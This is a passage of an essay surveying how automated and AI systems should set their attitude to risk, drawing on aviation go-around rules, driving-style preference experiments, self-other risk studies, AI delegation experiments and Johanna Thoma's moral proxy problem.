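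Incident reports would give a system a very different impression. Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, randomly selected 95 reports of unstable approaches that American airline crews had filed between 2012 and 2016. The crews had gone around in almost 37% of them, about 12 times the usual rate, so the reported events are clearly unrepresentative. Ross and Tomko tested whether nine factors, including fatigue, workload and time pressure, predicted which crews would continue. None was a statistically significant predictor, though a sample of 95 could easily miss a modest effect.

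### Changing the rule as well as the behavior

Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for compliance, follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and install systems that warn pilots automatically. They also recommend changing the rule, because pilots regard it as unrealistic. In a separate part of the survey, pilots gave their own thresholds for going around. They wanted the aircraft on the correct path by about 800 feet, but thought they could still correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet.

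The proposed rule has three checkpoints. At 1,000 feet the flaps and landing gear should be set, and at 500 feet the approach should be fully stable, but a crew that can still correct the problem may continue. At 300 feet, an unstable aircraft must go around. Blajev and Curtis check this height against an extreme case, in which the aircraft is falling at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. If the engines need eight seconds to produce enough thrust to climb, the aircraft loses

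$$\frac{1{,}500}{60} \times 8 = 200 \text{ feet},$$

which leaves 100 feet to spare. The later deadline would also spare crews many go-arounds from approaches that were only slightly unstable.

The Flight Safety Foundation wanted airlines to try the new criteria before it adopted them formally. Later that year, the Foundation (2017) proposed changing "shall" to "should" in the international description of a stable approach, in a presentation to the International Civil Aviation Organization.

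The British regulator is stricter. AIN reports its warning that a lower checkpoint in clear weather may lead to more rushed approaches and leave less time to go around. It lets a captain continue only if a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft or the position of other traffic, makes going around more dangerous. Two safety bodies with similar aims disagree about where the threshold should be, so a designer who programs a system to "follow the rule" is choosing one body's threshold over the other's.

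### Speed limits and following distances

Drivers break rules about as casually as pilots do. Britain's Department for Transport measures car speeds at places where junctions, sharp bends and cameras don't slow drivers down. In 2023, 45% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways and 44% on 30 mph roads, but only 10% on single-carriageway roads with the national limit of 60 mph. Many of those roads are narrow and winding, which probably keeps speeds down more than the limit does.

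Police guidance in England and Wales also generally suggests taking action only when a driver reaches 10% plus 2 mph above the speed limit, which is 35 mph on a 30 mph road and 79 mph on a motorway. A car that copied typical drivers would often break the law within this margin, which is a practical problem for manufacturers that let owners choose a driving profile, as Tesla does.

Britain's Highway Code advises a following distance of at least two seconds on fast roads, and at least four in the wet. At 70 mph, two seconds is about 63 meters. The rule is advisory, but a court can consider it when judging whether someone drove carelessly. The evidence on how closely drivers follow is weaker than the evidence on speed, because surveys often ask about tailgating instead of measuring gaps. In a survey published in 2016 by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, 51% of drivers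 admitted to tailgating on purpose in the past year. That figure doesn't show how often they did it or how close they got, and a system would need both to learn a distance.

### Where regulated thresholds come from

Regulators often base legal limits on what people already do, so a limit isn't always an independent standard for judging behavior. American traffic engineers have traditionally set many speed limits near the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below. If drivers speed up, a limit set this way can rise too. A self-driving car that obeyed such a limit would still be indirectly following human drivers' appetite for risk.

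The standard for aircraft equipment also began with past experience. Large airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe. Sharing the risk equally among them gives

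$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

per flight hour, or one in a billion, as the most that any one of these failures may contribute. The result looks like a precise judgment about safety, but it rests on an old accident rate, a round number of failures and a decision that the old rate was tolerable.

In guidance from 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that an individual worker should face at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The public's limit is stricter because workers usually have some choice about the danger and are paid to face it. The regulator regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for either group. Between these levels, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is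 grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

In this case practice is usually much safer than the limit. Accidents at work kill about 0.4 of every 100,000 British workers a year, which is about 1/250 of the limit of 1 in 1,000. Some workers face far more risk than the average, but few come near the limit. A system that treated the limit as a target could make a typical job about 250 times as deadly without exceeding it, though the system would violate the duty to keep reducing the risk. Replacing an operator's habits with a legal limit therefore doesn't always make a system more cautious.

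### Why practice and rules differ

When operators' practice differs from a rule, the operators may be reckless, the rule may be badly designed, or the operators may be responding to drawbacks that the rule leaves out. These explanations lead to different predictions.

The pilots mostly don't seem to have been reckless. Reckless pilots would know that the danger was high and accept it anyway, but those who continued rated the risk as low. Reckless pilots would also keep breaking the rule as conditions got worse, but crews aborted the worst approaches more often. And if recklessness were a personal trait, a small group would account for most violations, but crews break the rule 97% of the time, so violations can't be limited to a few bad pilots. Crews still landed from most of the egregious approaches, however, and recklessness may explain some of those landings.

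If the rule's criteria are poorly chosen, some ways of breaking it should be no more dangerous than following it. The best test would group unstable approaches by how far they were from the criteria, then compare the accident rate of landing from each group with that of going around. A single multiplier for all unstable approaches can't show this, because a few extremely unstable ones could produce most of the adverse events. The evidence that pilots and managers consider the rule too strict is a better sign that the criteria are poorly chosen, but they could be wrong.

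Experience is a poor guide to such rare dangers. If 1 in 10,000 continued unstable approaches ends in an accident, a pilot who makes ten of them a year for 30 years has a 97% chance of never having an accident. That pilot will probably retire believing that these landings are safe. The British regulator calls the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can mistake an uneventful landing for proof that the margin was adequate. A system that learned only from one pilot's results would make the same mistake.

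If drawbacks outside the rule explain noncompliance, compliance should rise when those drawbacks are reduced. *The Rare Go-Around* (Donoghue, 2012) lists delay, extra fuel, complications for air traffic control and frightened passengers among the drawbacks of going around. In the survey, pilots who continued their approach gave such pressures only modest weight, rating the influence of commercial pressure at 1.60 and peer pressure at 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 4. People may not notice or admit such influences, though, so a better test would be whether crews go around more often after an airline promises not to blame them for it. Blajev and Curtis heard from a couple of airlines whose compliance rates approach 100%, which suggests that management can change the behavior, but they do not say how those airlines did it.

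Even if the drawbacks of a go-around explain the gap, a system shouldn't necessarily take all of them into account. Fuel and the danger of the go-around still matter when software is flying, but embarrassment in front of a colleague does not. The regulator similarly rejects schedule pressure and a lack of confidence in flying a go-around as reasons for human crews to continue an approach. A system that could fly go-arounds more reliably than people would also have less reason to avoid them, so the right threshold for a pilot might be too lenient for the system.

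The explanations can all be partly true, and the wide differences between airlines make a single cause unlikely. Each explanation calls for a different design. If operators are reckless, the system should follow the rule. If they are responding to real costs, the designer should give the system those costs directly instead of having it infer them from landings. If the rule is at fault, the designer should press the regulator to change it, because a system that quietly corrects a safety rule would be hard for others to check.

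### AI developers without a stated threshold

Airlines have a rule that researchers can compare with what crews do, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems often lack one for the risks their products create. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common failings was not stating in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate. Developers also rarely ask the public how much risk would be acceptable, although the public would bear much of the harm.

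Most of these policies contain thresholds of another kind, based on abilities that would lead the company to add safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A policy can define these abilities exactly without specifying whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster once the safeguards are in place.

If a company doesn't state its risk tolerance, outsiders can only infer it from the systems the company releases. Releases are as ambiguous as the dispatcher's records, and a company may also release a dangerous model because it fears a competitor will release one first.

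## What people want from a machine that takes risks for them

A designer who has an operator's records and the written rules still doesn't know how much risk people want a machine to take for them. Experiments with passengers suggest that many people want a car to drive more calmly than they do. Yet much of the work on inferring driving style by algorithm is based on the assumption that drivers' records show what they want, so that an aggressive driver wants an aggressive car.

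### Riding in a car that drives like you

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption by having a simulated car drive people in their own style without telling them the style was theirs. Fifteen students, most of them aged 18 to 24, first drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. After practicing, each spent 15 to 20 minutes on a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually did.

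In a later session, the same students rode as passengers through six of these tasks, which the researchers combined into four tests. In each test they experienced four driving styles in random order: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Some people in pilot runs had recognized their own driving from quirks such as braking too early, so the researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, rearranged the tasks, and adjusted the brakes and steering. They also smoothed out sideways wobbles on the expressway without changing the distances between cars.

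The students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use. Basu's team also scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measures such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns. For 13 of the 15 students, their own driving scored between the aggressive and defensive styles.

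On average, students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one test. The preference for more defensive driving was clear in only two of the four tests, one with a lane change in front of a fast-approaching car and one with a left turn at a traffic light. In another test, several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. One of those several students, unaware that the car was repeating their own maneuver, complained that it "gave a lot of room".

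Depending on the test, 46% to 67% of students failed to identify their own driving style, but 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was their own. The style they thought was their own correlated at only 0.40 with their actual driving.

A designer could easily confuse how people drive, how they think they drive and how they want to be driven. Suppose a driver leaves a one-second gap, believes it is two seconds, and would feel comfortable as a passenger at two. A car that copied the driver's recorded behavior would leave one second. An owner who had asked for a car that "drives like me" would get what they literally asked for and still be disappointed. Basu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations may be the wrong source of data, because people can easily show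 how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven.

Another possible explanation for the high correlation is that students rated preference and similarity in the same interview. They may have decided which ride they liked, then assumed it resembled their own driving because they thought it was good driving. Asking people to describe their own driving would then be an indirect way of asking what they like. Under either explanation, the records would be a poor guide to their preferences.

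The study was small, and its main statistical test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The rides also lasted about four minutes at most, and the riders were under no time pressure. People in a hurry might prefer a car that takes more risks.

### Later studies of driving style

In a larger experiment with a more realistic simulator, people also preferred a gentler style to their own. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a real car cabin on a moving platform for *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. Of 42 participants, ten dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 steered along a five-kilometer virtual country road while software controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. Each person then rode in four styles, in clear weather and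 in rain. A passive style and a sporty one used settings from the 15th and 85th percentiles of real drivers. A third kept exactly to the center of the lane, with limits on acceleration and braking set at the average for real drivers, and the fourth replayed the person's own steering.

On a ten-point comfort scale, participants rated the passive style 8.4, the lane-centered style 7.9, their own driving 7.1 and the sporty style 5.8. Trust and satisfaction ratings followed the same order. Only 18% clearly recognized the replay of their own driving, and 23% saw no resemblance.

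This doesn't prove that participants wanted less risk than they take themselves. Many had never driven a simulator before, so the replays probably contained clumsy steering as well as deliberate choices. The lane-centered style was no gentler than an average driver's, yet participants rated it more reliable than their own replay, which suggests they valued steadiness too. This objection applies less to Basu's replays, which were smoothed. Her simulator also didn't move, so her students can't have preferred defensive driving because they disliked the forces of a fast turn.

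Other studies disagree. Haselberger and colleagues cite four in which people preferred their own style, two (including Basu's) in which they didn't, and two in which the answer depended on age. Of the 20 earlier experiments they compare, only two took place in ordinary highway traffic. One of those found that people experience a car's movements as more demanding when the car drives itself than when they drive. A passenger who can't brake may want a larger safety margin than a driver who can, even if both feel the same about the risk of a crash.

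The evidence from real roads is stronger on how drivers see their own driving than on what driving style they prefer. *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024) compared drivers' ratings of themselves with experts' ratings and found that aggressive drivers usually did not realize they were aggressive. Drivers also rated themselves as more aggressive on highways than in cities, while the experts saw little difference.

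What people say about automated cars may also be a poor guide to how they behave in one. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) put 12 people in a real autonomous car and gave them other tasks. Their attitudes toward autonomous driving did not predict how often they intervened or where they looked. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest connection, but no simulator study has shown that passengers who ask for a cautious car would keep that setting for a year.

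### How people choose for one another

Like a doctor or a financial adviser, an AI agent makes choices whose consequences fall on someone else. If people consistently took less risk for others than for themselves, that might be a model for the agent to follow. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) tests whether they do by combining 49 studies, with 7,576 participants, that compared choices people made for themselves with choices they made for someone who had no say.

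The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Type of decision | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Relationships | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Financial, all | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Financial, gains only | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.33 |
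| Financial, losses only | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |

The overall average is almost exactly zero because differences in opposite directions cancel out. People were bolder on a friend's behalf about matters such as asking someone out, and more cautious about another person's medical treatment. These differences are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen person deciding on treatment for someone else would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person deciding for themselves about 57% of the time.

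People took slightly more financial risk with gains when choosing for others than for themselves, though this result was borderline, and they took less risk with losses. Since people usually avoid risk with their own gains and seek it with their own losses, both changes bring their choices closer to risk neutrality. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people feel less emotion about a stranger's money, which reduces the usual distortions. For medical and relationship decisions, they suggest that people follow social expectations, which favor caution about someone's health and risk-taking in relationships.

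Individuals' choices can also change without changing the average. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, where the choices affected real recipients, cautious participants took more risk for strangers than for themselves, and bold participants took less. These changes cancel out if the two groups are about the same size. Participants took no more or less risk for friends than for themselves. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* raises the possibility that people who don't know what the recipients want default to expected value because it is the easiest standard to justify.

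Other reviews also find small average differences. Pavel Atanasov's earlier analysis of 18 studies found that people were 0.15 standard deviations more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, 2021). The difference was 0.33 when losses were possible and close to zero when they weren't. A later analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found an average difference of 0.10.

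Most of these studies used students or other laypeople, and professionals may behave differently. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian employees, including financial advisers and hospital managers. The employees made hypothetical choices about pensions, layoffs or pay, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. They took no consistently different amount of risk for others than for themselves, but in all four experiments they took more risk when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations, so they might have missed one as small as Polman and Wu's.

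How people learn the odds may also matter. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people were more cautious with others' gains than with their own when they had learned the odds from experience, but not when the researchers described the odds to them. Pilots, doctors and dispatchers learn many of their odds from experience, so results from laboratory lotteries may not apply to them.

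A designer therefore can't use one standard correction to convert the risks people take for themselves into the risks they would take for others. These studies also don't show what the people affected wanted. A doctor who takes fewer risks with patients' health than with their own may be respecting the patients' wishes or may fear a lawsuit.

### Handing a gamble to an AI

Delegation experiments address more directly whether people want an AI system to match their attitude to risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar pairs for them. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another copy the written instructions. Participants then made the new choices themselves, without knowing that their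 answers would be used to test the agents. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, so everyone had a reason to take the task seriously.

The agent given a person's past choices matched 74% of that person's new choices, compared with 71% for the agent given written instructions. With no information about the person, the agent matched 65%, so most of its accuracy came from general patterns in how people choose. Two carefully selected past choices worked as well as the written instructions.

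Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same past choices, accuracy rose to 73%. The gap between the two agents was also larger for people whose choices showed patterns like the Allais paradox, which are harder to describe with a simple rule. But some participants may have written instructions for better choices than they expected to make themselves. A person who tends to take the sure payment might tell the agent to choose the option with the higher average payoff, and the agent would then score badly for following that instruction.

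Participants also had to choose which agent would act for them. Of those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. Yet 82% of all participants picked an agent they expected to match them at least as well as the other, which suggests that people value a match when the stakes are a few dollars. However, both agents were designed to copy the participant, so nobody could choose one that was deliberately bolder or more cautious.

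People may not ask an AI system for a different attitude to risk because they assume it already shares theirs. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants made choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, their predictions were closer to the average human choice than to the model's, and individuals expected the model to choose much as they had. Experience with AI did not noticeably reduce the error.

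A simplified version of their model shows how this can lead people to delegate too much. Let $\theta$ be the distance between a person's ideal choice and the average person's, and suppose the AI always makes the average person's choice. If the harm from a poor match grows with the square of the distance, delegating costs this person $\theta^2$. Someone who believes that the AI has moved a fraction $\rho$ of the way toward their own taste expects to lose only

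$$(1-\rho)^2\theta^2.$$

If $\rho$ is one half, the person expects a quarter of the true loss. A very cautious investor might hand over a portfolio with that expectation and discover how much risk the system really takes only after a crash. So a user who never changes the risk setting has not necessarily approved of it.

People may not let an AI act for them even if it accurately matches their preferences. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built AI advisers around the values of 121 participants and asked the participants which advisers they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all the advisers 12% of the time when they only wanted advice, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and came from everyday moral dilemmas, so the study doesn't show how people would treat a gamble.

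People may be less wary when they have an actual tool in front of them. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students managed posts and user accounts on a website, 50 of them with an AI assistant. The researchers found no sign that students avoided giving the assistant riskier jobs, such as deleting records. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it. But the website existed only for the experiment, so a wrong deletion would have done the students little harm.

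### Blame for bold and cautious failures

People might also judge a machine by how it fails. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged an AI system and its user after a harmful outcome. They held the AI more responsible than the user and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome. The experiment did not vary whether the AI was bold or cautious, and no published study seems to compare blame for the two.

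The comparison would be useful because one kind of failure is more visible than the other. The dispatcher's slow route loses ten minutes at a time, while the losses on the other route are concentrated in a rare incident. If customers blame the company for the incident but hardly notice the daily delays, the company has a reason to make the system more cautious than its customers would want. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that fear of blame also affects human decision makers, making them seek sure gains and avoid sure losses for others. The prediction about losses conflicts with Batteux's average, so blame can't be the whole explanation.

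### Users' wishes and other people's risks

Many passengers in the driving experiments liked their own driving less than a gentler alternative, which weakens the usual argument that copying users gives them what they want. A company that copies an owner's habits for the owner's sake should at least let the owner try something else. The evidence doesn't justify making every system more cautious, though. Some of Basu's students preferred their own style, and the lottery experiment gives no reason to think people want an agent to be more timid with their money than they are.

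These preferences may also be temporary. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that passengers may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. If today's passengers want a wide margin because they doubt the car's competence, a good safety record could change their preference without changing their attitude to risk.

A user's preference also doesn't tell us what other people would accept. A passenger's enjoyment of a car that pulls out into small gaps is no reason for the driver who has to brake to put up with it. Even a preference for gentle driving can shift risk onto someone else. In Haselberger's simulator, the passive style was set to drive about 22 centimeters to the right of the lane's center as an oncoming truck passed. Passengers found this style the most relaxing, but on a real road it would leave less space for a cyclist at the edge.

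## Whose attitude to risk should count

A self-driving car's owner, its maker and a cyclist beside it may each want the car to take a different level of risk. Measuring their wishes more accurately would not settle whose should prevail. Philosophers disagree about this partly because some see the machine as a stand-in for one person, while others see it as a single product that makes the same choice thousands of times.

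### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. A proxy represents its user, as an attorney or a personal assistant does, so it should share the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool produces results the user wants, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or tightly limits it. An agent that negotiates by email in its user's name is a proxy, and it misrepresents the user if it gambles on demands the user would never make. An investment fund is a tool. One broker's conservative model portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a largest loss of 14%, and its aggressive one returned 10% with a largest loss of 44%. An investor can choose between them without anyone measuring their attitude to risk.

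The role that suits an agent depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser secretly bets a cautious client's savings on a long shot and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure of having enough money, the client has lost nothing. If the client also cares about not being exposed to such gambles, the adviser did some harm even though the bet paid off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* finds a strong case for copying a person's attitude when the person values safety in itself. The case is weaker when caution is only a means to an end. Such caution might matter no more than a shopper's habit of picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which nobody has a duty to respect. Caution may also be part of someone's character, but even a cautious person might want a bolder representative.

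An operator can also have more than one aversion to risk, and an agent that copies the operator has to decide which to follow. Many savers dislike risk in each investment and also dislike the risk of a poor retirement. An agent that makes the safe choice every time respects the first aversion, but will almost certainly leave the saver with less money for retirement than a mixed portfolio would.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care in either role. They compare a reckless motorist, who knowingly drives with bad brakes, with a negligent one, who never has them checked. A developer who doesn't test how an agent behaves at different risk settings resembles the negligent motorist. They want developers to publish the results in terms users understand, such as the percentage of flights a travel agent's customers miss and the time they spend in airports. Informed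 users then share some of the responsibility, though that may not excuse a developer who sells a financial agent willing to put all of a client's money into lottery tickets.

Developers have duties to other people too. If bold agents become common in a market, they may push up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to compete. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to driving in Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit and cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. These duties give developers reasons to limit what a proxy copies, but they don't determine how cautious the agent should be.

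### The moral proxy problem

The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf a machine makes decisions, and calls this the moral proxy problem. One answer is the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator. Another is whoever controls many machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator. The designer in effect makes thousands of decisions together, while the individual faces only one.

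This difference sometimes has no practical effect. If every driver would benefit from a common driving style that prevents traffic jams, each has their own reasons to accept the rule a designer would choose. Thoma therefore looks at cases where coordination brings no benefit and one machine's result does not affect another's.

In the first case, a rescue center must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral center would choose it. Thoma expects that many people would choose the certain rescue, even with time to think, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Buchak's formula can represent their choice. With $r(p) = p^2$, the second option is worth $0.5^2 \times 3 = 0.75$ lives,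 which is less than the one life saved by the first.

Now suppose a designer has to set one policy for 100 such choices. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. The other policy saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the 100 attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{33} \binom{100}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0004,$$

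or about 1 in 2,300. Thoma gives the figure only as less than 0.5%, so her case is even stronger than she suggests. A designer who still insisted on the certain rescues would be giving up about 50 lives to avoid a very small chance of doing worse.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the odds, however. Thoma also considers a version in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three, or 1.02 lives on average. Over 100 rescues, the risky policy then has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Its average advantage grows in proportion to the number of rescues, $n$, while the typical size of good or bad luck grows with the square root of $n$. Each attempt adds 0.02 lives on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.42. For the chance of doing worse to fall to 1%, the center needs

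$$0.02\,n \approx 2.33 \times 1.42\sqrt{n},$$

which gives about 27,000 rescues. A designer who expects only a few hundred could reasonably remain cautious.

Risk neutrality can also be defended in a single rescue. The online comment *Rawls’ veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value* describes someone who could be any of 500 people in danger. That person has an 80% chance of survival under one option and 90% under another, so they should prefer the second, even if it risks everyone dying together. In Thoma's case, someone who could be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of survival if the team goes to the first accident and 37.5% if it goes to the second. Because each victim either lives or dies, both cautious and bold people should prefer the higher chance. But real victims know which accident they are in, and the person at the first has no reason to agree, so the argument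 works only if the rescuers should ignore that knowledge.

### A hundred thousand lane changes

Thoma's other case is a self-driving car on a British road with two lanes in each direction. The car is in the left lane, and a person is stumbling along the roadside ahead. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it moves right, it has a 0.1% chance of colliding with a car coming up from behind, which would kill that car's two occupants. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

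Staying in lane kills 0.003 people on average, and changing lanes kills 0.002. Thoma expects many people to stay anyway, to rule out killing two people. The table shows the outcomes over 100,000 independent cases.

| Policy | Expected deaths | Chance of an unusual result |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 300 | 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 |
| Always change lanes | 200 | 0.7% chance of more than 250 |

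Thoma puts the first of these chances below 0.1%, which is slightly too low, but the error doesn't affect her argument. The chance that always changing lanes kills more people than always staying in lane is only about 1 in 10,000.

This case is a less convincing example of ordinary caution than the rescue. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths and the better chance of killing nobody, 99.9% compared with 99.7%. Even with $r(p) = p^2$, which was cautious enough to favour the certain rescue, changing lanes gives about 0.004 risk-weighted deaths and staying gives about 0.006. A driver who judged by CVaR would stay only if they considered no more than the worst 0.2% of outcomes. People who stay are probably responding to something else, such as a reluctance to steer into a new danger. Thoma asks readers to assume that no such difference matters, but that is hard to do when imagining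 the scene.

The cases still show why the two viewpoints can conflict. An individual gets only one result, while a designer with enough independent cases can nearly count on the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues give a simpler example, a coin flip that pays \$1,000 on heads and costs \$750 on tails. Many people would refuse one flip but accept 100. The average gain is \$125 per flip, and the chance of having lost money after 100 flips is about 7%.

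The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that a person who refused one flip and accepted 100 would be hard to fit into orthodox expected utility theory. In Thoma's conflict, the individual and the designer are different people with different choices, so neither has to be inconsistent. She also observes that the usual risk-neutral design of AI systems already favors the designer's view, though few engineers seem to have noticed this.

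### When copies fail together

The argument from many cases to risk neutrality works only if the outcomes are independent. Thoma states this assumption, but it is doubtful for machines that run the same software. Suppose one hidden flaw determines whether all 100 risky rescues succeed or all fail. The risky policy then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. This is the original gamble on a larger scale, so repetition has not reduced the risk.

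Most real systems would fall between these extremes. If each case has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two cases have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average result over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate. The second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so adding more cars can't average it away.

In the lane-change case, suppose there is a 5% chance that every car misjudges the speed of approaching traffic, which raises the chance of a fatal crash to 0.5%, and that otherwise the chance is about 0.08%. The overall probability is still 0.1%, and the expected number of deaths over 100,000 cases is still 200. But there is now a 5% chance of about 1,000 deaths, compared with the 300 expected if the cars always stay in their lane. A regulator might reasonably refuse that gamble. Staying in lane could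 also carry a shared fault, such as every car misjudging pedestrians, so the regulator would need to compare both policies.

A software update could cause many self-driving cars to start making the same new mistake at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems can do.

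Correlated failures weaken the case for risk neutrality, but they don't strengthen the case for copying the user's attitude to risk, because no single driver ever had to consider losses across the whole fleet. A designer could be cautious about shared faults while remaining risk neutral about independent ones. For example, the company could run different software in different cars, or update a few thousand cars before the rest.

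### The price of each answer

Thoma doesn't conclude that the designer should always decide. One reason to let individuals decide is liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and other powerful bodies should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, letting users set their own would respect this principle. But over enough independent cases, cautious settings will almost certainly produce worse results overall, and Thoma thinks supporters of personal settings have not dealt with this problem.

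Liberal neutrality is most persuasive when the person choosing also bears the loss, as with someone's own savings. In both of Thoma's cases, the potential victims are other people. The rescue coordinator isn't in either accident, and the car's passenger is safe whichever way it steers. Respecting the passenger's attitude to risk means letting one person's temperament decide which other people face danger.

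Responsibility is also hard to assign. If a designer makes cars risk neutral, users may have to answer for choices they would never have made. If the designer copies cautious users, it seems unfair to blame the designer for the extra deaths. Many writers say that designers and users share responsibility, but Thoma argues that this is harder to defend when each can say that the other's viewpoint produced the result. Users also tend to be closer to the harm. They may witness the crash and live with the memory, and they may feel responsible even though they had no control over the design.

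One party can control how a system handles risk while another takes most of the blame, as an accident in March 2018 shows. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night. Uber had disabled one automatic braking system, and its replacement waited a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also criticized the company's safety culture. The company had decided how to trade false alarms against missed emergencies, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who had believed the braking system was on.

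Most cars will never meet a stumbling pedestrian, so it seems unfair to blame the few owners whose cars do through bad luck. This is an argument for holding companies or groups of users responsible instead. If responsibility belongs to whoever controls the fleet, it makes sense to judge the choice from their perspective too.

But that would give companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and machines would sometimes act against what most people would choose after careful thought. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that a few firms could make choices that millions of people once made separately. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they have no comparable power over a company's default settings. Thoma leaves the question open and says it should be decided in each context, since a machine can't treat the same choice both as a single case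 and as part of a group of a hundred thousand.

### When the person's attitude is unknown

Human professionals already choose for others, and philosophers have given three answers about which attitude to risk they should use, which *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* calls permissive, required and deferential. On the permissive view, the person choosing may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, morality requires one attitude, whatever either person prefers. On the deferential view, the person choosing should follow the other person's attitude, as far as they can find it out.

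Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk-seeking patients* describes Nicholas Makins's argument for deference in medicine. Doctors already consider how much a patient values each outcome, and he thinks they should also consider the patient's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens disagrees. He thinks people can reasonably be more cautious when choosing for others than those others would be for themselves, because the person choosing has to answer for a bad outcome. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* replies that if the choice really belongs to the person choosing, it is unclear why they may be more cautious but not bolder.

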